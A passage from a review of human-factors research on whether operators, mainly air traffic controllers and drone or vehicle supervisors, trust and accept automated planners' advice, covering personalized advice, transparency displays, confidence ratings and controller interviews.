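A later European project, MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), replaced the replays with advice from computer models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested three kinds of advice on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyzed results from 32.

Controllers resolved 36 conflicts by hand and returned four to six weeks later to judge the advice. The personal advice followed each controller's own pattern. The group advice came from software trained on many controllers' solutions. The optimized advice came from software that used none of the controllers' solutions. It learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible. Controllers could adjust the advice before carrying it out.

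The main experiment used two conflicts, with the aircraft's paths crossing at 68 degrees in one and 134 degrees in the other.

| Site and conflict | How much controllers agreed with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | More with optimized advice than with personal or group advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | More with personal and optimized advice than with group advice |
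| Sweden, 134 degrees | More with personal and group advice than with optimized advice |

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary, says that personalization affected controllers' responses, but "not in a uniform direction". One explanation is that the personal advice didn't closely match each controller's preferences. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they constructed the advice themselves from six solutions per conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left between aircraft.

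In the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers rated the optimized advice as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice. Their preference for the optimized advice is therefore consistent with the idea that people like familiar advice, since it may have been the more familiar of the two.

The "optimized" advice also differed considerably between the two sites, where the designers had given the software different options. In Italy, the advice was meant to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart and came 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it was meant to keep them more than 10 miles apart and came at least a minute and a half in. The optimized advice in Sweden came later and called for a wider separation than most of the personal advice.

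The distance between the aircraft seems to have mattered a great deal. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the target in the optimized advice generally responded better than those who preferred a different distance. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, when the display included the target distance, the typical controller in the first group left the distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the second changed it by 2.6 miles. In the other Italian conflict, however, the second group agreed more with the advice when the display gave no reasons. Still, the overall pattern suggests that a planner could match the one or two features an operator cares about most without copying the whole solution.

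### Starting with familiar plans

Westin and colleagues proposed in 2015 that new automation should at first give advice that matches each controller's own style. As trust grows, the automation would move toward better solutions, and might eventually teach the controller something. The proposal addresses the problem that people may need to use a system before they trust it, but may be unwilling to use it until they do.

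The trust-aware robot uses a version of the same idea and provides the most direct evidence for it. People came to trust the robot, and it could still use efficient plans in the later rounds. None of the air traffic studies tested a gradual shift, so they show at most that people initially respond better to familiar advice.

The robot's success may not carry over to mission planners, because it depended partly on people looking away. An operator who has to approve every plan sees every surprise. In the model, when ω is 1 and P is zero, each expected plan raises trust one level and each strange plan lowers it one level, so the planner would need one expected plan for every strange one to keep trust steady. Milder surprises would reduce trust less, which is a reason to make the shift in small steps.

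Familiar plans can also be bad. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that copying a controller's decisions will sometimes copy the controller's errors. The familiar plan for the two drones loses one of them. Starting with familiar plans is defensible only where they are safe and nearly as good as the best plan. The planner has to check this for each task, because a large loss on one task can cancel the gains from many others, as the robot's fourth task shows.

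A more serious objection is that familiar plans may lead operators to trust a planner more than they should. Westin warns that personalized systems can influence trust regardless of their performance and reliability. In MUFASA, controllers accepted three-quarters of the advice that replayed their own solutions, although no software behind it could resolve a conflict. The advice was workable, so accepting it was reasonable, but it was no evidence that the system could handle a conflict the controller had never seen.

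Zahedi and Sreedharan avoid this problem by assuming the robot's model is correct, in which case complete trust does no harm. They acknowledge that a robot whose model might be wrong should account for the risk of failing while nobody is watching and not encourage complete trust.

One way to meet the objection would be to start with tasks where the best plan is also the one the operator expects. The operator's trust would then rest on the planner's real performance. That trust might still be too high for harder tasks, so the operator would need to see how the planner performs on those before relying on it for them.

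The MAHALO team took a more cautious position than the 2015 proposal. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, advise against making imitation the main goal, because copying individual controllers could make the whole system less efficient. They recommend looking for the best solution first, adjusting it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explaining any departure from those preferences. They also recommend checking how well personalized advice performs, as well as whether controllers accept it.

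But Cocchioni and colleagues also conclude that a system doesn't need to explain its advice as long as it is "doing the right thing", their term for giving advice that matches what the controller would have done. They call advice that doesn't match "a strange thing". This equates the familiar solution with the right one. When the familiar solution is wrong, a controller who sees only familiar advice has no reason to ask for an explanation and no way to discover the mistake.

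Another approach is to build controllers' working practices into the planner, so that its best plans are less likely to look strange. In *Solution Space Path Planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) developed a route planner for air traffic control that searches the same kind of map of safe and unsafe options that some controllers' displays show. The planner limits how sharply aircraft turn and favors straight routes with few turns, without copying any individual's decisions. In a simulated Dutch sector, it still found near-optimal routes in about 4 milliseconds on average. Zou and colleagues expect controllers to find such routes easier to understand and accept, but they have not yet tested this with users.

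## Experiments that show operators the planner's reasons

To gain operators' trust, a planner can explain the better plan instead of replacing it with one they expect. In theory, a single fact may be enough, such as that drone B can fly only 50 km. Researchers have tested explanations mainly by varying transparency, their term for how much of the software's reasoning appears on the screen. Most of these experiments use a simpler task than planning a whole mission. The software recommends an option, and the participant accepts it or picks another.

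### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments build on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which came out of the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted what an operator might need to see into three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the software is doing and what it intends to do.
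- Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

The levels come from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the parts of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. Each level builds on the one before, but a display can leave one out. For example, an operator with only seconds to decide might do best seeing just the proposed action and its expected result.

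Chen and colleagues describe a display, designed by Kilgore and Voshell, that shows the reasons for assigning a vehicle. A vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and more solid if it suits the task better. A nearby vehicle without the right sensor therefore appears as a large, faint icon, perhaps next to a smaller, solid one for a better-equipped vehicle farther away. The operator can quickly see why the planner did not choose the closest vehicle.

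Kilgore and Voshell also proposed showing each vehicle's fuel as a grid of blocks. Each planned task takes up some of the blocks, and a red line marks the point at which the vehicle has to refuel.

A display can give the operator several true reasons and still omit the one that explains the plan. In the earlier two-drone example, if the icons reflected only travel time and sensors, drone B would look like the obvious choice for target T2, since it is closer than A and may be just as well equipped. The operator would need the fuel grid to see that B didn't have enough fuel to get home.

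Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to raise trust in every case. If the operator learns that a plan is based on an old weather report, trust in it should fall. The aim is for operators to accept more good plans and reject more bad ones, so a higher trust rating alone doesn't mean that a display works.

Their advice on level 3 also shows how easily an explanation can become persuasion. They recommend giving a military mission's chance of success instead of its chance of failure, because people react strongly to possible losses. A 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure are the same forecast, but operators may approve more plans when they see the first.

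### Choosing between two recommended plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported an early test of the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and the software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

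The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Real planners are similarly brittle. Participants performed better and trusted the software more as transparency increased, without taking longer to respond or reporting a higher workload.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base in a similar task. The simplest display showed a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes. A second added the software's reasoning, and a third also showed the uncertainties in the plans. With the fuller displays, participants performed better and had better-calibrated trust, and their workload did not rise significantly. However, they responded more slowly, probably because they had more to read. That could be a problem with a planner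 that offers a new plan every 30 seconds.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed the early experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In one of them, more transparency made participants better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. Later experiments have mostly found an improvement only in accepting correct proposals.

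### Airline pilots and a diversion planner

In the experiments with two recommended plans, the software was often wrong, so participants had good reason to doubt it. A NASA experiment is closer to the case where operators doubt a sound plan. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016), 12 airline pilots worked at a simulated ground station, diverting aircraft that couldn't land at their planned destinations. Each pilot handled six scenarios with six aircraft each, under time pressure.

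The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. It estimated the risk of each option from factors such as weather, distance, runway length and the number of people living under the approach. It always recommended the option it rated best.

The recommended landing had an 80% to 100% chance of success for half the aircraft. For the other half, the chance was only 40% to 65%, but every alternative was riskier. Success meant landing on the first attempt, so a failure could simply mean circling around to try again.

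The pilots used three versions of the display. The first gave only the recommendation, the second added the chance of success, and the third also gave reasons for each phase of the flight. In all three, pilots could look up the data behind the recommendation.

Pilots' trust was lowest with the recommendation alone and highest with the reasons. The reported statistics imply that the display accounted for about 29% of the variation in trust, after setting aside differences in how trusting each pilot was overall. That is a large effect by the usual standards, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from 12 people.

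| What pilots did | Recommendation only | With the chance of success, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the planner's data, lower-risk flights | About 62% | 28% to 34% |
| Checked the planner's data, higher-risk flights | 65% | 41% to 44% |
| Looked at other airports, lower-risk flights | 74% | 37% to 38% |
| Looked at other airports, higher-risk flights | 73% | 76% to 78% |

When pilots saw that a landing was likely to succeed, they checked less and looked at fewer alternatives. They kept looking for a better airport about three-quarters of the time when the chance of success was low, whichever display they had. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the risk estimate but were not convinced that the planner had found the best option.

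Another explanation is that the display didn't answer the pilots' main question, which was whether another airport would be better. It could show that a landing had a 55% chance of success, but to compare that with other airports, pilots had to ask the planner to evaluate them. The researchers counted this as exploring alternatives, so some of the exploring may have been a search for a missing explanation rather than a sign of distrust. The written reasons made almost no difference to how often pilots checked or explored, perhaps because they described only the recommended landing.

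Pilots followed the recommendation between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the display and the risk. The paper's abstract says that agreement rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. On higher-risk flights, two of the 12 pilots followed every recommendation when they had the full reasons, compared with five when they had none.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The recommended airport was the best one by the planner's formula, but a pilot could sensibly have used a different formula. Pilots said that in a real emergency they would care whether the airport had facilities for their airline, which was not among the main factors in the planner's estimate. Before the experiment, two experts who tried the scenarios also asked to change how heavily the planner weighed factors such as crosswinds and airport facilities.

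Even with the fullest explanation, not everyone understood how the planner worked. In an interview afterward, one pilot suggested improving its decisions with what was effectively the method it already used.

### Checking the software's arithmetic

The largest recent set of experiments comes from the University of Western Australia. Participants choose one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission by comparing how long each would take to arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Lower is better on all three measures. Each measure has a weight, and hazards along a vehicle's path change its scores. Software called the Recommender suggests a vehicle, and the participant accepts it or picks the other one.

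Suppose arrival time and detectability each have a weight of 40%, and fuel has a weight of 20%. Vehicle 1 would arrive in 20 minutes and vehicle 2 in 25. Vehicle 1 also uses less fuel, but vehicle 2 is harder to detect. Vehicle 1 is better on measures worth 60%, so it is the right choice. Now suppose a storm on vehicle 1's path delays it by 10 minutes. Vehicle 2 would then arrive first, making it better on measures worth 80%. If the Recommender does not account for the storm, it will still suggest vehicle 1.

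The low-transparency display shows how much weight the Recommender gives each measure. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each measure, a bar chart of the scores, and a symbol for every hazard it took into account. A participant who sees a storm on the map but no storm symbol on the chart can tell that the Recommender mistakenly left the storm out.

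*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared the full display with a medium version that showed the final scores but not the hazards behind them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared low with high transparency. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) repeated that comparison in two experiments and also let participants choose a display.

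| Experiment | Participants | Reliability of the advice | Good advice accepted, less → more transparency | Bad advice rejected | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% → 94% | No significant difference | 18.0 → 13.5 seconds |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) | 131 | 75% | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73%, not significant | 11.7 → 10.7 seconds |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), first | 73 | 80% | 88% → 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
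| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), second | 88 | 80% | Rose | No significant difference | Fell |

(Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate.)

In all four experiments, more transparency led people to accept more good advice but not to reject significantly more bad advice. The benefit to the 2024 participants was modest: they made the right choice on about 86.5% of missions with high transparency and 82.5% with low. Accepting all the advice would have made them right on 75%.

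Transparency had less effect on trust. In the 2024 experiment, average trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. Gegoff and colleagues found no effect of transparency on trust, but a large effect of reliability. People rated their trust in the 90% reliable version at 3.14 and in the 65% reliable version at 2.30. Participants seem to have based their trust mostly on how well the software had performed.

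Transparency did, however, help people accept good advice from a system with a poor track record. With the medium display, people accepted less of the good advice from the less reliable version, but with the full display this difference was no longer significant. People still didn't trust the less reliable version much, but they could recognize when it was right. For a planner that is good at some tasks and poor at others, this may be more useful than a general increase in trust.

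### What a bias toward agreement means

The 2024 and 2025 papers both warn that transparency can make people more biased toward agreeing with the software. This sounds as if people accept more bad advice, but the 2024 figures show otherwise. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) from how strongly they lean toward accepting either (bias). If H is the share of good advice that people accept and F is the share of bad advice that they accept, then

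sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative bias means people lean toward accepting advice.

In the 2024 experiment, high transparency raised H from about 0.86 to 0.91, while F fell from 0.28 to 0.27. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity rose from about 1.66 to 1.95 and bias moved from −0.25 to −0.36. The paper's own figures differ slightly because the researchers calculated each person's scores before averaging. The stronger lean toward agreement comes entirely from accepting more good advice, which is a benefit, but people still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice.

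### When people choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) thought people might read explanations more carefully if they had asked for them, so in both experiments they let participants choose between the low- and high-transparency displays on each mission. Participants chose the high-transparency display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it didn't delay them or clutter the screen. Twelve of the 73 participants in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it.

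In the first experiment, people tended to choose the fuller display for missions they had rated as harder. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

People were no more accurate when they had a choice than when they used either fixed display. In the second experiment, trust was slightly higher with a choice than with the fixed low-transparency display, but no higher than with the fixed high-transparency one. As in the experiments with adjustable forecasts and adjustable goals, people may have liked having control even though it didn't improve their results.

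These findings suggest that designers should be careful about putting explanations behind a button. A strange-looking plan gives the operator a reason to press it, but a bad plan can look ordinary, and the operator may then approve it without seeing the reasons that would have exposed the mistake.

People may also need practice to benefit from a fuller display. In the second 2025 experiment, high transparency made no measurable difference in the first 50 missions. In the last 50, people with high transparency accepted more good advice and told good advice from bad more accurately than those with low transparency. A short test with new users could therefore fail to show a display's benefits.

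### When explanations fail to catch bad plans

Gegoff and colleagues hoped that transparency would stop people from accepting mistakes by highly reliable software. With the full display, participants rejected 76% of the bad recommendations from the less reliable version but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. The screen showed the evidence of the error in both cases, so people who expected good advice probably checked it less closely. With the medium display, participants rejected 67% of the more reliable version's mistakes, so the full display made little difference.

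Some theorists argue that checking reliable software less often is sensible because most checks find nothing. That may be true for an operator watching several vehicles. But operators who do this give explanations the least attention when the planner has a good record, and such a planner can still make a serious mistake.

In a 2021 vehicle-selection study by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected less of the bad advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad, according to a 2024 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues.

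Julia Wright, who also worked on the SAT report, and her colleagues found in 2016 that explanation can help only up to a point. Participants guided a convoy while software suggested changes to its route, about a third of which were wrong. People who saw the software's reasons made better decisions and accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who didn't. But those who got even more detail about the reasons did worse than those who got less, and became more complacent, accepting suggestions without checking them properly.

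The type of automation also matters. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, displays that showed the automation's activity beside each piece of equipment helped operators respond to problems. In the third, software ran much of the plant, and separate displays showed its current and past activities. Operators with those displays noticed fewer process deviations and checked less system information. A mission planner is more like the plantwide software, because it also coordinates many parts at once.

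### Displaying the software's confidence

Level 3 of the SAT model includes uncertainty, so a confidence rating might help people decide which advice to check. In the 2024 Western Australian experiment, half the participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these ratings meant 90% and 60%, and those figures were accurate.

People followed the software's advice more often when its confidence rating was high. They accepted 91% of its good advice, compared with 87% when the rating was moderate, but rejected only 64% of its bad advice, compared with 74%. The two effects roughly canceled out, and on average the ratings improved neither accuracy nor trust.

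Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from software that recommended which way to turn. Half also saw the software's confidence as a percentage. This group followed 75.3% of the recommendations and the other group followed 72.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratings didn't significantly change how often people followed bad advice either.

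The ratings may have been uninformative, because they ran only from 65% to 80% while the advice's actual accuracy ran from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. The experiment therefore shows that weak confidence information doesn't help, but leaves open whether better information would. The 2024 experiment is stronger evidence on that question because its ratings matched the software's real accuracy.

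### The overall record

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency published between 2000 and the start of 2021. The results were mixed, but on the whole, transparency improved situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, particularly when people responded to proposals or supervised automation. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used people who were not experts in the task.

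A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens was more positive. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium positive effect on their speed. Transparency also increased their situation awareness and how much they depended on the automation.

If most of the advice is good, people can become more accurate just by accepting more of it, without catching more mistakes. This accounts for almost all of the four-point improvement in the 2024 experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 when they pooled six experiments from their own laboratory. More transparency led people to accept more good advice, decide faster and trust the software more, but not to reject more bad advice. Earlier work had also found that transparency didn't make up for the accuracy people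 lost to time pressure or extra tasks.

### Assignments without reasons

*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino et al., November 2026) gives an idea of how much people can work out when software assigns tasks without giving reasons. Fourteen people worked with a robot arm to assemble two tangram figures, which are puzzles made of flat geometric pieces. In one version of the task, the software decided who would place each piece and showed the assignments on a screen.

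The software assigned pieces by a simple rule. Some had to be placed before others, and among those available, it favored giving the person the closest one. Only 31% of participants correctly identified these factors afterward, while 38% said they couldn't understand the assignments and about 30% said they hadn't paid attention. Each figure represents only four or five people, but an operator would have to guess far more factors to understand a mission planner's choices.

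Participants who didn't understand the assignments didn't always trust the robot less. One preferred this version because the robot seemed to be following a strategy, and trusted it without knowing what the strategy was. Opacity can therefore lead to too much trust as well as too little.

In the other version, people chose their own pieces and could tell the robot what to do in ordinary language. They found the robot's choices clearer and more predictable, and 12 of the 14 preferred working this way. But this tested control more than explanation, because someone who has just told a robot to finish the figure on the left already knows why it is working there.

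### Finding mistakes or accepting strange plans

Most of these experiments don't test whether an explanation can restore trust in an optimal plan that looks wrong. In the vehicle-selection tasks, some advice was deliberately bad, and participants could earn a bonus for choosing correctly. This is a good way to test whether transparency helps people decide when to rely on software. But when participants accept more good advice, that doesn't show the advice had ever looked wrong to them. They may have rejected it before because of an arithmetic mistake or because they ran out of time.

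The Western Australian participants also had all the information they needed to solve the problem themselves. The weights, hazards and original scores were on the screen, and the software was wrong only when it overlooked or miscalculated a hazard. In terms of model reconciliation, they weren't missing any constraints that the planner used. An operator who doesn't know drone B's range is missing one. The planner can show the figure of 50 km, but the operator may have no way to check it, and a mistyped range would look just as convincing.

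The first ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues comes closer to testing strange but correct advice. The 72 participants had learned a navigation rule that called for turning right and passing behind the other ship, but sometimes the best move was to turn left. When the software's advice was correct, participants followed 82% of its right-turn recommendations but only 61% of its left-turn ones. The rule also counted toward their scores, which may have given them another reason to resist turning left.

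Participants knew that the software took the rule into account. Pharmer and colleagues credit this explanation with raising acceptance of correct left-turn advice from 48% in an earlier study to 61%. But the two groups took part in different studies, and the software's method had also changed. The paper's introduction also gives the earlier study's figure for following left-turn advice as 63%, which would mean there was no improvement. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept advice that looks strange, though the gap between left and right turns is good evidence that people are less willing to accept such advice.

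The NASA experiment has the opposite limitation. Explanations did raise trust, but nobody recorded which recommendations looked strange to the pilots, so the results don't show whether trust rose most for those. They also don't show whether the extra trust was well calibrated, because the planner always recommended the option it rated best.

### More information or a direct answer

All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues varied how much information people saw, not whether the display answered their question. An operator who expected drone B to go to T2 wants to know why it isn't going there. A screen showing every vehicle's speed, sensors, fuel and range contains the answer, but the operator has to find it and work out what it means. A message that B would run out of fuel 10 km from base gives the answer directly. Minimally complete explanations are based on the same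 idea.

When there are only two options, a good display can show how they compare before the operator asks. The Recommender's bar chart puts both vehicles side by side, so anyone who expected the other vehicle to be chosen can see how it scored. Kilgore and Voshell's icons do the same for a small group of vehicles. A plan for a whole mission can have more than a billion alternatives, too many to compare on a screen, so the software has to find out or guess which one the operator has in mind.

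The NASA pilots could request the planner's evaluation of another airport. When the recommended landing was risky, they looked at other airports on 73% of flights with no explanation and on 78% of flights with the fullest explanation.

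## What working operators say about unexpected plans

Most of the transparency experiments didn't record which recommendations looked wrong to participants, or why. Interviews and think-aloud sessions with working operators give some idea of both, but they can't show whether a disputed plan was good. People also don't always describe their own preferences accurately, as the Swedish controllers in the follow-up to MUFASA showed.

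### Two planners in a simulated sector

The most direct testimony comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched two experimental planners, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector, the block of airspace that one controller normally handles. The controllers commented aloud on each planner's decisions and on whether the display helped them follow its reasoning. The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the number of controllers, so the sessions show what kinds of objections controllers raise but not how common each one is.

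Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. It chooses an aircraft's next instruction and doesn't plan beyond that. Falcon is an optimizer. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and altitudes. An evolutionary algorithm then varies the routes, searching for efficient ones that keep aircraft apart and deliver them to the next sector as agreed.

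For any aircraft, the display highlighted the others that the planner identified as limiting where that aircraft could safely go. The display also listed recent instructions and, for Falcon, drew the complete plan.

The highlighting helped controllers find faults. Hawk treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, it would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. They judged Hawk too cautious, and the display gave them a good reason to trust it less in such situations.

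Hawk also kept assigning headings to flight AKK8 when the controllers thought it could resume its own navigation. They couldn't understand why, and called this "over controlling".

The controllers liked being able to see Falcon's plan for every flight but found the plans "a lot to interpret", whereas Hawk was easier to follow.

Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a planner whose behavior is transparent and safe if it falls short of their standards for good controlling. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, list two aims besides safety: orderliness, which means giving as few instructions as possible, and getting aircraft through the sector quickly. Unnecessary instructions make work for the controller and the pilot. Hawk's handling of AKK8 could therefore have kept every aircraft apart and still been poor work, and explaining Hawk's rules would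 not have improved it.

One controller described becoming "a lot more negative" when a planner failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, and more negative still when it happened again. Repeated odd plans can mislead an operator who doesn't know the constraint behind them, but this controller knew what was missing. The second failure suggested that the first was not a fluke, which was a good reason to distrust the planner's early planning, though not necessarily the rest of its work.

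### Professional standards as a test of plans

An exam offers some evidence on whether the controllers' objections were correct, which the think-aloud sessions don't show. Carvell and colleagues tested Hawk and Falcon on an adapted version of the simulator exam that NATS gives its trainee controllers. Each planner ran three half-hour exercises from a hidden test set. An instructor graded every run, and a certified assessor then used the instructors' reports to decide whether the planner was satisfactory in each area.

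| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling technique | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass, so both planners failed. Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the rules allow, but the assessor marked it down for safety because in several situations it had not *ensured* that they would stay apart. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft safely apart even if the controller says nothing more.

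Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another whose path it will cross. A planner might calculate that the first aircraft will be 2,000 feet above the second by the time they cross, and clear it to climb all the way. If the pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs slowly, the two could end up at the same altitude. A well-trained controller would hold the first aircraft 1,000 feet below the second until they had passed each other. This is less efficient, but it doesn't depend on the aircraft climbing as predicted.

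The exam therefore complicates the claim that controllers distrust safe planners. Hawk and Falcon were safe in that they kept aircraft apart, but neither met the profession's safety standard. If the versions controllers watched in the think-aloud sessions had the same weakness, some of the distrust may have been about safety.

Falcon's grades also depended heavily on what its developers included in the optimization problem. They had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint, and Falcon got full marks for coordination. Its technique was less like what NATS teaches, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to Falcon choosing highly optimized paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

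The planners were also not necessarily producing the best plans their methods allowed. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an article from CANSO, the air traffic management industry's trade body, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one planner looked so that it could keep up with the exam. That planner then sometimes planned poorly over the long term, so a controller who found its plans shortsighted would have been right.

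Hawk's first assessor complained, much like the controller who missed an early plan, that its plans were short-term and didn't always take in the bigger picture. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts sooner and position aircraft in advance, and its planning was satisfactory on the second attempt. Better explanations of the old plans would not have resolved the objection, because the plans themselves needed to improve.

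Professional judgment is only a moderately precise test of a plan. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by the planners. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. The instructors agreed about as much on the planners' runs as on the trainees'. Their standards are more than personal taste, but a single controller's objection isn't enough to show that a plan is bad.

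A plan can also depart from usual practice for a good reason. One controller quoted in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) pointed out that software can consider a flight's whole route, whereas a controller handles one sector. A small, early speed change might look pointless in that sector but save time later.

Another Bluebird planner, Mallard, builds professional practice into its search. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) argue that optimizers often produce routes that meet every constraint but look "erratic or robotic" to controllers, which reduces trust. They offer this as background and didn't test it. They also point out that such routes are hard to put into standard radio phrases.

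Mallard works through a ranked list of maneuvers that controllers already use. It simulates each one with different winds, slow pilot responses and a loss of radio contact, and accepts the first complete plan that stays safe, even if a later one might be shorter. Unlike strategic conformance, which matches one controller's habits, Mallard follows those of the profession. UK controllers and instructors who went through example scenarios said its logic was broadly familiar. Mallard has not yet taken the full exam, so it is too early to say whether familiar maneuvers also make it a better controller.

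### Two meanings of "illogical"

An operator who calls a plan illogical may mean "I cannot see why the planner did this" or "I can see why, and a professional would not do it." An explanation can resolve only the first objection. Once the operator of the two drones learns that B's range is 50 km, the swap makes sense. But when the display showed that Hawk was allowing for a 12-knot difference in speed, it confirmed the controllers' objection. To win them over, the developers would have to change the plan or show that it works better by standards the controllers accept.

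The controllers may have complained about AKK8 because Hawk had detected a conflict they had missed, or because Hawk lacked a good rule for letting aircraft resume their own navigation. An explanation might have changed their minds in the first case, but in the second it would have shown that they were right. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving operators the reason for a plan and then asking again whether it makes sense.

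Many operators might reject an unexpected plan without waiting for an explanation. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four nations. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. All eight would accept the advice if it matched their own assessment, and seven would not need an explanation. If they thought a simple turn would be enough, more would reject the advice than accept it, and only half would want to know the reason.

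One controller said, "mostly if I reject [the advisory], I don't need explanation." Another said that an explanation could completely change the decision, for instance by pointing out something the controller had overlooked. Someone who rejects advice without hearing the reason treats every disagreement as a matter of professional judgment, and so may never learn about a missing constraint. Five of the eight controllers also saw no need for explanations when they doubted the system itself, partly because they would doubt the explanations too. The group was small and the system was imagined, and controllers might behave differently with real traffic. But their answers suggest that an explanation may come too late if it appears only after the operator has decided.

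### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Controllers already rely on imperfect software. For their 2025 study, Procter and Rouncefield observed work in two UK operations rooms and training in simulators. They also held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers and spoke to instructors at a training college.

One controller recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", so controllers had to learn to weed out the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and knew when to be careful with it. These figures are impressions, not measured error rates, but both controllers knew roughly where the errors would occur. Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours", which are close to what Lee and See call specificity, and argue that a tool doesn't have to be perfect if its users can recognize its weak spots.

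Controllers learn these weak spots from experience and from colleagues. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, add that controllers also compare one tool with another and use what they know about how each one works. Trust between controllers develops in a similar way. They take shortcuts with colleagues whose style they know well, and work more cautiously and formally with newcomers. But even a newcomer has passed the required training, which gives colleagues a baseline of trust. A new planner has no shared history with controllers and no qualification, though passing an exam like NATS's could provide something similar to a qualification.

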